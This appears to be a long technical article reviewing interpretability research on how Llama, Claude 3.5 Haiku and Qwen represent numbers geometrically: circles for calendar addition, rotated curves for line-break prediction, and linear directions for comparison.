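Llama's errors are evidence against the idea that it adds months by turning a dial. With months numbered from January, Llama was always right when the month plus the offset was 12 or less, right 68% of the time when the sum was between 13 and 24, and right 31% of the time when it was higher. On a dial, adding four months takes the same turn from November as from January, so it should be no harder. Llama also did poorly on explicit questions about remainders, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?".

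To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search at the last token of the prompt. They searched separately for subspaces that hold the starting month, the offset and the answer. The table shows how often patching each subspace gave the predicted answer, just before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
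|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after this MLP, the success rate for the starting month drops by about 80 points. A researcher can no longer swap the month and keep the offset, because the model has begun to combine them. The researchers searched each of the four tasks separately and found the same layer each time. In plain addition, the two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP, so the model probably does some of the combining earlier.

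If Llama combined the month and the offset by rotating the circle of months, the circle should be present where it combines them. Probes detect the circle at the word "August" in many layers, but at the end of the question they don't detect it reliably until layers 22 to 25. This is fairly weak evidence against rotation by itself, because the probes used only the five largest principal components.

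### Fourteen first, then February

A stronger test is to check whether Llama computes the sum itself, such as 14 or 26, before converting it to a month. Both sums correspond to February, so a method that only moves around a circle of 12 months would not need to distinguish them, as ordinary addition would.

Feucht and colleagues looked for these numbers by patching between tasks. For example, they took the activation from "6 + 8 =" in layer 18 and inserted the relevant part of it into a question about months. Llama tended to answer "February", whatever month the question was about. For months, such patches worked about as often as Llama normally answers correctly, and across the three calendar tasks they worked at least 40% of the time.

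They also patched in the other direction, inserting the activation from "six months after August" into a plain sum, and Llama tended to output 14. Questions with the same answer month gave different numbers when their sums differed, such as 9 and 21 for September. The patch never made a month more likely as the answer. So at layer 18 the activation holds something that later layers use as the number 14, and the model has not yet turned it into February.

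This experiment also shows where many of Llama's mistakes happen. For questions about months that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch still revealed the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time, which means Llama had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum to the right month.

Oddly, the patch often raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 was the most likely answer. If both count as correct, the patches from months into addition succeeded more than 60% of the time. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it processes months. The circles it uses for numbers would also lead it to confuse 14 with 114, as the next example shows.

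### Working out 18 + 4

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to read the answer's position on circles of different periods. With these probes, they found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in the sums, and circles with the same periods in the calendar questions.

To answer "what time is four hours after 18:00?", the model needs to add 18 and 4. On a circle of period 5, each step is a fifth of a turn, or 72°. The number 18 is at 216° after three full turns, and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°. That is the position of 22 and every other number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The other circles work the same way.

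| Period | One step | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 36° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 18° | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 separate neighbouring numbers much better than the circle of period 100, which matters because a network reads angles imprecisely. With exact angles, the circle of period 10 would make those of period 2 and 5 redundant, since any number that ends in 2 is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Suppose that the correct sum is 22 and that later layers score each candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, as small modular-addition networks do. Then 22 scores 1 on every circle, while 21 scores 0.998 on the circle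 of period 100, 0.81 on that of period 10, 0.31 on that of period 5, and −1 on that of period 2. Across the last three circles, 22 scores 3 in total and 21 scores 0.12.

The number 12 also scores 3 on the three small circles, so they can't separate it from 22. On the circle of period 20, 12 and 22 are on opposite sides. The circle of period 50 separates 22 from 2, 42 and 62. No circle in the set separates 22 from 122, because all six periods divide evenly into 100. The same confusion occurred between 14 and 114 in the patching experiment.

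To test whether Llama uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues set the position on each one to match a chosen number and let the model continue. For example, setting the circles to 6 in the question "what month is four months after March?" should change the answer from July to June. This method steered the answers to all three kinds of calendar question, even though the probes were trained only on plain sums. Averaged over all the questions, the intended answer usually became the most likely one.

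### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that move the activation to the right place on each circle. They picked out 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace that holds the answer to plain sums. Nearly all the neurons they found the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

They then set the activations of these neurons to zero. In a separate test, they zeroed all the other neurons in the same MLP and left the rest of the model unchanged.

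| Task | Unmodified model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 kept in this MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

Llama needs these few neurons for most of the sums, whereas it could do without the plane for carrying a one. Accuracy stays well above chance without the neurons, so other parts of the model must also contribute. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons, the new addition errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the researchers had missed some neurons with long periods.

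The 28 neurons fall into groups by period. The activation of a period-5 neuron rises and falls every five numbers as the sum increases, and the neuron writes along the plane of the period-5 circle. Llama's neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the first reading is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven.

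Multiplying readings like these could supply the products in the formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. If one neuron computes cos a cos b and another computes sin a sin b, together they can produce cos(a + b), though neither can alone. Feucht and colleagues propose only in general terms that the gating helps combine the two inputs. In plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both inputs in both readings.

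The researchers observed how the neurons work together. Each neuron has a fixed arrow in the plane of its circle, and its activation stretches, shrinks or reverses that arrow. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows of each period add up to one that points approximately to the position of 22. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

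### One neuron's rule is part of a group's circle

These groups suggest how the helix and bag-of-rules accounts could both be right. Suppose a neuron is active when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Viewed alone, it is a rule of thumb that favours 2, 7, 12 and so on, but plotted with the other period-5 neurons, it is one of several arrows that together specify a point on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues described many neurons of this kind. A neuron with a period of 100 might look like one of their range rules, since it is active over a long run of consecutive numbers.

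The geometric description groups the neurons by period, explains why several neurons share each period, and predicts the direction of their combined output, none of which a list of unrelated rules would predict. But a rule for two identical numbers has no obvious place on a circle, and the 28 neurons do addition in one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues covered subtraction, multiplication and division across many layers.

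Some independent evidence also supports the reuse of these neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three other Llama 3 models use a common set of neurons for written sums, word problems and Python code. When a model got a problem right in one format and wrong in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The successful run had already produced the right answer, so this result shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it.

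The circles that help Llama add months have periods with no obvious connection to the calendar. The most visible circle, whose period does match the calendar, represents the month at the start and reappears when the model has nearly finished, but it doesn't compute the sum. The researchers used patching to find the right layer and show that it held a number. Earlier work on the number helix suggested which periods to look for.

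### How much remains unexplained

Feucht and colleagues report that steering worked reliably only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. They take this to suggest that the circles "alone may not fully override downstream computation". Even then, results varied between questions. Steering largely failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". They also acknowledge that they picked the 28 neurons using a cut-off chosen by eye.

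The results for weekdays are less consistent than those for months. In the patching experiments, Llama behaved as if Monday were number 5, but steering worked best when Saturday was numbered 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, though removing the 28 neurons clearly makes its answers about weekdays worse.

The researchers didn't study how Llama gets from 14 to February, where many of its errors occur. It could subtract 12, look up 14 in a table, use the circle of months or do something else. They also tested only addition in a single model, so "four months before July" may work differently.

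*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful when interpreting number shapes. The researchers examined activations at the final equals sign during two-digit addition and multiplication, in the three models where Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. They asked whether a probe can read a quantity, whether the activations for it form a definite shape, whether the shape belongs to that quantity, and whether the output depends on it. In 81% of the cases where they could judge the third question, the shape appeared to come from related quantities. For instance, the last digit of an answer depends on the last digits of the two inputs. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests, though the researchers consider this count conservative. The shapes still had causal effects, since editing only the few directions that a shape occupies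 had about 61% of the effect of editing everything the probe had found.

Goodfire, where several of the paper's authors work, describes the Llama result more confidently in its own summary. It says "the proof is in the steering" and calls the circles "real computational objects used by the network". In a footnote, it acknowledges that the researchers enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, which makes the story "compelling, but incomplete".

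Steering is an odd choice of proof because it needs the caveat about activation size more than the other evidence does. The patches between sums and months used activations of natural size, and they show that Llama computes 14 before it produces February. Removing the 28 neurons shows that most of Llama's sums depend on them. These experiments make a good case that Llama adds with circles in layer 18. The summary's broader claim that neural networks compute with the geometry of their representations would need similar experiments on other models and tasks.

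## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where a line breaks

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width, and a language model trained on such text has to predict the line breaks as well as the words. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this. This is probably the strongest case of a language model operating on curves, because the paper traces the operation to the weights of particular attention heads.

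The main example stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", where the next word should be "aluminum". The line already has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The line width is 50, but the text doesn't state it. The first line shows only that the width is between 49 and 52, because that line has 49 characters and the next word would have brought it to 53. Haiku predicts a line break with probability 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, and Haiku writes it.

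Haiku's input is a list of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. To decide where to break a line, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word, which it hasn't written yet. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku had usually adapted to the width by the third line.

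### A curve for the character count

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages form a twisting curve like a helix rather than a straight line. The linear probe still works on this curve for the same reason that your height on a spiral staircase shows how many steps you have climbed.

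To test whether Haiku uses the curve, they set the subspace containing it to zero in one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on the loss for other tokens. Then, in three early layers, they edited the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for a different count. Changing only the six coordinates in the subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The averages came from real text, so these edits were similar in size to differences that occur naturally, unlike the enlarged circles used to steer Llama's sums.

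Several attention heads build the curve together. One head in the first layer attends only to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. If all its attention is on the line break, the line must be short, and the head adds vectors for counts of 5 to 20 characters. If none of it is, the line is probably at least eight tokens long, and the head adds vectors for a count of about 40, with a correction for unusually short or long tokens. Other heads do the same at other distances. Each head's output lies almost along a straight ray, but the outputs of five heads add up to a curve that predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding the important heads of the second layer raises the R² to 0.97.

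### Turning one curve onto another

Haiku represents the width of each finished line on a second curve, at the line-break token that ends the line. To find how close the current line is to its limit, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width at that earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that make this comparison using the count in the query and the width in the key.

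In the residual stream, the probe vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine is still only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that a boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the curves until they nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1. The matrices also shift one curve along the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the edge is a few characters away. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

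Yao and colleagues' objection to measuring angles among queries and keys could be raised against the cosine of nearly 1. But the objection doesn't apply to the attention itself, which the researchers also measured and found to depend on the distance to the edge as expected.

Suppose counts and widths are both positions on a circle, spaced 2° per character, and the head rotates every count by a further 10°. A count of 45 then lines up with a width of 50. The score is the cosine of the angle between the rotated count and the width, so it depends only on the number of characters left. If the count and the width were single numbers on a line, the dot product would just multiply them, and the product doesn't determine how many characters are left.

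| Count | Width | Characters left | Score on the circle | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 1 | 2,250 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 9,500 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | −0.17 | 4,500 |

If the representation is a straight line, a half-empty row scores higher than a nearly full one. A matrix can stretch that line and a constant can shift it, but neither makes the product depend only on the space left in the row. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason the model needs more than one dimension.

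The argument is a little too strong. If each vector also had a constant coordinate, the head could take the dot product of (count, 1) and (1, −width), which is the count minus the width. Neurons can also compare numbers along straight directions, as Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen.

Their other reason, resolution, seems more convincing. The vectors for neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for later layers to distinguish them despite noise. With equal steps along a line from the origin, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale vectors to a standard length before each layer, which would remove most of the difference in length. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

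Extra dimensions also make the comparison sharper, as the second wave did for the months. On the circle above, the score is 0.77 at 20 characters from the best distance. Adding waves that turn two and three times as fast, with equal weight on all three, lowers that score to 0.15.

A single boundary head can't distinguish every number of characters left in the line, because its output is almost one-dimensional. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Together, their outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of characters left evenly spaced along it. Zeroing this plane again mainly affected the prediction of line breaks, and substituting a different number of characters left changed Haiku's prediction in the aluminum example.

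### Why the curve ripples

The vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts have negative cosines, and those for still more distant ones have positive cosines again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the echo that a sharp signal leaves in an electronic filter. They attribute it to packing many values into few dimensions. Each count's vector could be similar to its neighbours' and at right angles to all the others in 150 dimensions, but not in six.

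Suppose each of twelve points around a circle should have a cosine of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the rest. As with the months, the best approximation in five dimensions keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues, which are the constant wave and the waves with one and two cycles.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cosine | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
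| Cosine in five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The peak is now too wide, and the cosine dips below zero, then rises again on the far side. In three dimensions, such a curve looks rippled. The ripples have little effect on a boundary head, because attention gives most of its weight to the highest scores and the rebound is small.

Karkada and colleagues derived similar ripples from the statistics of text. Gurnee and colleagues also produced them in a simulation with no waves built in. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the others. In three dimensions, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to the shapes Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

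Packing alone doesn't explain how a boundary head can slide the curve along itself. For most rippled curves, including those from the simulation, no single matrix moves every point along by the same amount. A single matrix can do this for a curve made of waves, as it did for the months, and Haiku's curve is close to one. Waves capture at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, even though it represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

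### Whether the next word fits

About nine tenths of the way through the model, the activations represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word. Each set of values lies on a gentle curve, and the two curves are nearly at right angles to each other.

The characters left and the characters needed can be treated as the first and second coordinates of a point. In the example, 8 characters are left. "Aluminum" needs 9 with its space, so its point is (8, 9), and "tin" needs 4, so its point is (8, 4). The diagonal through (1, 1) and (2, 2) separates words that fit from words that don't. If both quantities increased along the same direction, the model would have only their sum, so it couldn't distinguish 8 left and 9 needed from 9 left and 8 needed.

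Gurnee and colleagues found a plane that separates the averages in this way and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that if you randomly pick one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the plane ranks the first above the second 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku predicts the wrong next word.

The evidence for this step is weaker than for the boundary heads, since it shows that a plane can separate the cases but not that later layers use it. Gurnee and colleagues think the separation is part of the explanation but the model must do something more for words of several tokens. They also considered whether Haiku gives the line break the probability that would have gone to every word too long to fit. It apparently doesn't, because removing the line breaks changed the predicted words in other ways.

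### Character pairs that mislead the model

If the account is right, some changes to the text alone should upset the count. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. Programmers use this pair as a marker in records of changes to code, where it makes sense to start counting from the marker.

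They put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the next break properly. To check whether inserting any characters would have the same effect, they tried 180 pairs. Most reduced the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these also occur in code or as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the probability more.

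The trick also worked when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. This is good evidence because they designed the trick from their knowledge of the mechanism and didn't use artificial activations. But it supports the role of the counting heads rather than the exact shape of the curve, because a model that kept its count in another form could be misled the same way if it used these heads.

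### Two descriptions of one mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues started with probes and patches rather than the curve, and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width. They then used a ten-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder and drew a graph of which features influence which others in the aluminum example. On the word "called", one active feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65.

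Ten such features cover the whole range. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Adding the features in these proportions reproduces the curve for all 150 counts quite closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

The features and the curve are therefore two descriptions of the same representation, so a boundary head can also be described in two ways. In terms of features, the head connects pairs such as "the current count is 35–50" and "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". With ten features for the count and ten for the width, there would be a hundred connections. In terms of curves, the head makes one rotation with an offset.

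Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the first description a "complexity tax", but they don't think it makes the description false. A curve is the shorter description only if researchers can say what varies along it, which is easy for a character count but much harder for most concepts. Gurnee and colleagues used only features for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum". The geometric analysis took a lot of their time, and they say they would probably not have found the curves without the features.

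This makes it harder to say that Haiku computes with curves rather than with features. The stronger claim about the algorithm still holds for the boundary heads, because the rotation is in their weights and predicts when they attend to the line break. But the researchers didn't establish how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles documents whose width changes.

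### Similar curves in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped a thousand web documents at 150 characters and tested models from five families.

| Model | R² of the best linear probe | Layer of the best probe | Variance in three components |
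|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 5 | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

The curve is less clear than in Haiku and appears later, and three dimensions hold most of it. Training text seems to explain more of the differences between models than size does. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%.

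In Llama, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the wrapped lines. This may reflect the experiment more than Llama itself, since PCA tends to produce slow waves that fit the range of the data.

The T-Tech results are only correlations, but Llama-3.1-8B does use this part of its activations. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three main directions of the model's count curve at layer 5, and its line breaks missed the right width by much more. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. They also reduced the model's errors by training it towards a cleaner helix.

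Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has heads that match the boundary heads more closely. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its target length. As in Haiku, different heads respond most at different distances from the target.

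The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state the target length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, Llama predicts that a third will be the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. Llama then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The keys for target length and the queries for current position lie on similar curves, with the same ringing. In two of the heads, the curves line up where the position equals the target length, but in the third head the alignment is skewed towards longer targets.

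Probes built from the heads' output also responded near the ends of tweets, table cells and haiku lines. The evidence that the curves match Haiku's comes from cosine similarities and plots rather than edits. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

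## How Qwen compares two numbers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents numbers on a curve, but to pick the larger of two, it mostly uses a single straight direction through that curve. Haiku, in contrast, rotates one curve of numbers onto another to work out how much room is left on a line of text. Hindupur and colleagues traced Qwen's comparison from the prompt to the answer in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, whose title is a reply to the Haiku study's.

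The researchers gave Qwen one worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and then asked for the maximum of two new numbers. Qwen got all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers right. To map the geometry, the researchers recorded its activations on 1,000 random pairs, each in both orders. They used 128 other examples to find directions and 400 to test them. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so they chose pairs with different first digits so that the first digit of the answer would show which number Qwen picked.

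### Position rather than value

When Qwen compares two numbers, it passes forward the position of the larger one, not its value. We can test this by saving part of Qwen's activations on the pair (60, 10) and inserting it into a run on (3, 10), where the right answer is 10. Qwen then outputs 3, whereas it would output 60 if the saved part held the answer itself. Later layers treat the first number as the larger one and copy it from the prompt, which still contains 3.

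The test is demanding because a patch succeeds only if Qwen outputs the smaller number, which it never does on unpatched two-digit questions.

### One direction through the curve

After layer 13, the activations at the first number form a curve when plotted on two of their principal components. The principal components there had little effect on Qwen's answer, so Hindupur and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction, u, along which a number's position rises with its size, though not in equal steps. Patching only u made Qwen name the smaller number in 94% of cases. At the second number, the first principal component worked well enough. A direction they trained there partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number itself.

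We should be cautious about u because patching the whole activation at the first number succeeded only 7% of the time, even though it makes the same change along u. The rest of the activation must counteract that change. In GPT-2, a direction with more effect than the whole layer was a warning sign that the search had found a path the model doesn't normally use.

Other evidence makes that less likely here. A second search from a different random start found almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The number also appears in the output of one attention head in the next layer. With three-digit numbers, the two searches found less similar directions (a cosine of 0.82), and the patches worked in 86% and 80% of cases.

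### Adding the numbers on separate directions

Head 14 of layer 14 attends to the first number, whatever its value, and copies its size to the position of the second. The residual stream there already holds the second number along a direction v₂, and the head adds the first along another direction, v₁. The two are almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08, so the sum keeps the numbers apart:

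x = v₁ f₁(first number) + v₂ f₂(second number)

Here f₁ and f₂ stand for the uneven scales on which the position along each direction rises.

We can draw this as a plane with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. If we ignore the uneven scales, (60, 10) lies below the diagonal, where the first number is larger, and (3, 10) lies above it. Patching along v₁ moves the point horizontally from (3, 10) to (60, 10), across the diagonal. When the researchers moved the activation around the actual plane, Qwen's preference for one number over the other also changed across a roughly straight boundary.

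The table shows how often each patch made Qwen's answer begin with the right digit. All the patches except the first were at the position of the second number.

| What they patched | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| v₁ alone, after the head's output joins the stream | 71% | not tested |
| v₂ alone | 0% | 79% |
| v₁ and v₂ separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
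| The whole plane | 81% | 94.8% |
| Everything after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The plane has only two of the stream's 3,584 dimensions, yet patching it works almost as well as patching the entire stream. Patching v₁ inside the output of head 14 succeeded only 46% of the time, compared with 71% in the stream, so other heads may also write along this direction.

### Comparing in small regions

Qwen splits the comparison into smaller ranges of numbers, although a single straight line divides the plane of number pairs into the two possible answers. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers within such a range. For example, a neuron might be active only when both numbers lie between 30 and 50 and the second is larger. Qwen's gated neurons suit this method because the gate can limit a neuron's response to part of the plane.

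In layer 15, other neurons combine these local results. Over the whole range, they respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively otherwise. Several of them write along one direction, which holds the answer as a yes or no. The researchers trained this direction on cases where the first number changed. Patching it succeeded every time in such cases, but only 65.5% of the time when the second number changed, so it may not capture the whole answer.

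To find the neurons, Hindupur and colleagues estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two layers contributed to the patch's effect. They ranked the neurons once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were in the top 20 both times. Freezing these twelve removed much of the patch's effect.

That doesn't prove that Qwen needs these neurons to compare numbers. The researchers say they are claiming only that the neurons are sufficient, since Qwen may have other ways to reach the same answer. The test on Llama's 28 addition neurons gave stronger evidence of necessity, because removing them made Llama get most of the sums wrong.

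### Three numbers

Given three numbers, Qwen seems to compute whether each number after the first is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, the result is yes at 70 and no at 20. After layer 15, each result is represented along one direction. At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that Qwen may check the numbers from last to first and select the first one marked "yes", but they haven't tested this.

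With three numbers, each number again lies along its own direction, and neurons compare them within regions of the resulting space. But patches at the third number rarely changed the answer, so the researchers measured how far the patches shifted the scores of the possible answers. This account is therefore less secure than the one for two numbers.

### Other comparisons and other models

There is some evidence that models use straight directions for less explicit comparisons. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked three models, including the same Qwen, questions such as whether one person was born before another. They found a direction for birth year and pushed the activation at the second name along it. This changed the answer more often than a push in a random direction. But they counted every changed answer, including changes the push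 should not have produced, and the result depended heavily on how hard they pushed. For latitudes, which they tested only in Llama 3 8B, the direction did little better than a random one, though Llama answered only 56% of those questions correctly.

Even if Qwen compares other ordered concepts by the same method, it probably uses a different direction for each. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that a pretrained language model has no single direction for order. Each ordered concept, such as size adjectives from tiny to gigantic, has its own subspace. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to concepts that fit on a number line, not cyclic ones like months, and they tested only the maximum. They also studied only one model, which has 7 billion parameters, so it remains open whether much larger models compare numbers this way.

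### A model that only finds the maximum

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, used a much smaller model to investigate what the rest of the curve is for if one direction is enough for comparing. The model reads a hundred random numbers between 1 and 1,000, and after each one it has to output the largest so far. For example, the correct outputs for 40, 70, 20 are 40, 70, 70.

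The model has a learned vector for each number, one attention step and a readout. Its queries, keys and values are the number vectors themselves, so its computation must rely entirely on their geometry. In each of four training runs, the model got more than 99.9% of its outputs right. An earlier study, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), used a similar one-layer model to find the largest of four numbers. Hindupur, Fel and Ba cite it as a precedent because that model's attention also relied mainly on one direction representing size.

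### Why the cheapest comparison can't name the number

When the model reads 20 after 70, attention has to pick out 70, so the dot product of the vectors for 20 and 70 must be larger than that of the vector for 20 with itself. For vectors of given lengths, the dot product is greatest when they point the same way. The shortest vectors that achieve the required margins therefore all lie on one ray from the origin, with larger numbers farther out. This arrangement has the smallest sum of squared lengths, which is the measure Hindupur, Fel and Ba use.

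To output the number, the readout then scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of that answer's vector with the vector attention retrieved. On a ray, the vector for 70 is a longer copy of the vector for 20. The extra length multiplies every answer's score by the same factor, so the answer that scores highest for 20 also scores highest for 70.

An example with three numbers shows the problem and one way to solve it. Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the readout's vectors for them are (2, −1), (4, −4) and (6, −9). The solution is to shift the line of numbers off the origin by changing the second coordinate of each number's vector from 0 to 1.

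| Number to name | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the ray | Scores of 1, 2 and 3 on the shifted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, **6** | **1**, 0, −3 |
| 2 | 4, 8, **12** | 3, **4**, 3 |
| 3 | 6, 12, **18** | 5, 8, **9** |

The readout always outputs 3 on the ray but is always correct on the shifted line. Comparison still works on the shifted line because the extra coordinate adds 1 to every dot product between two numbers.

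So the model needs something besides the ray to name a number, but it doesn't need a curve. The trained model developed a curve anyway, even with a different readout that could have named numbers on a ray. Hindupur, Fel and Ba suggest that the curve comes from a symmetry like the one Karkada and colleagues found in text, where similarity depends only on the gap between two values. They don't know why random numbers would produce this symmetry.

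The two jobs conflict in another way. To find a maximum, the vector for 20 must match the vector for 70 better than it matches itself. If the readout used the same vectors, it would score 70 above 20 even when the answer was 20. A model of this kind therefore needs separate sets of vectors for input and output.

### Swapping order and identity

In the trained model, numbers lie in almost perfect order along the first principal component, which holds 70% of the variance. Hindupur, Fel and Ba call this the order component. It accounts for nearly all the variation in the comparison scores. The remainder, which contains the curve, lets the readout distinguish one number from another.

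They tested this division by patching. In the sequence 1, 40, 20, 60, 80, for example, one can replace part of the vector for 40 with the matching part of the vector for 85. If the division is right, the outputs should be:

| What comes from 85 | At 40 | At 20 | At 60 | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Order only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Everything except order | 85 | 85 | 60 | 80 |
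| The whole vector | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Patching only the order component should make the model treat the token as larger than 60 and 80 while still identifying it as 40. The new order appeared at 40% of the positions where the effect could be seen, and the new number's identity appeared at under 1%. Patching everything except the order component produced the new identity at 92% of positions and the new order at under 3%.

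The 40% figure may be low because the inserted number was only slightly larger than the largest of the others. When the gap was small, the patched token usually got the highest attention score, but other tokens got attention too, so the output often didn't match the patched token. In another test, the researchers gave a losing number the order of a number that would have won, and the model output the losing number 87% of the time. Patches along other directions had no effect, but they were also much smaller, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

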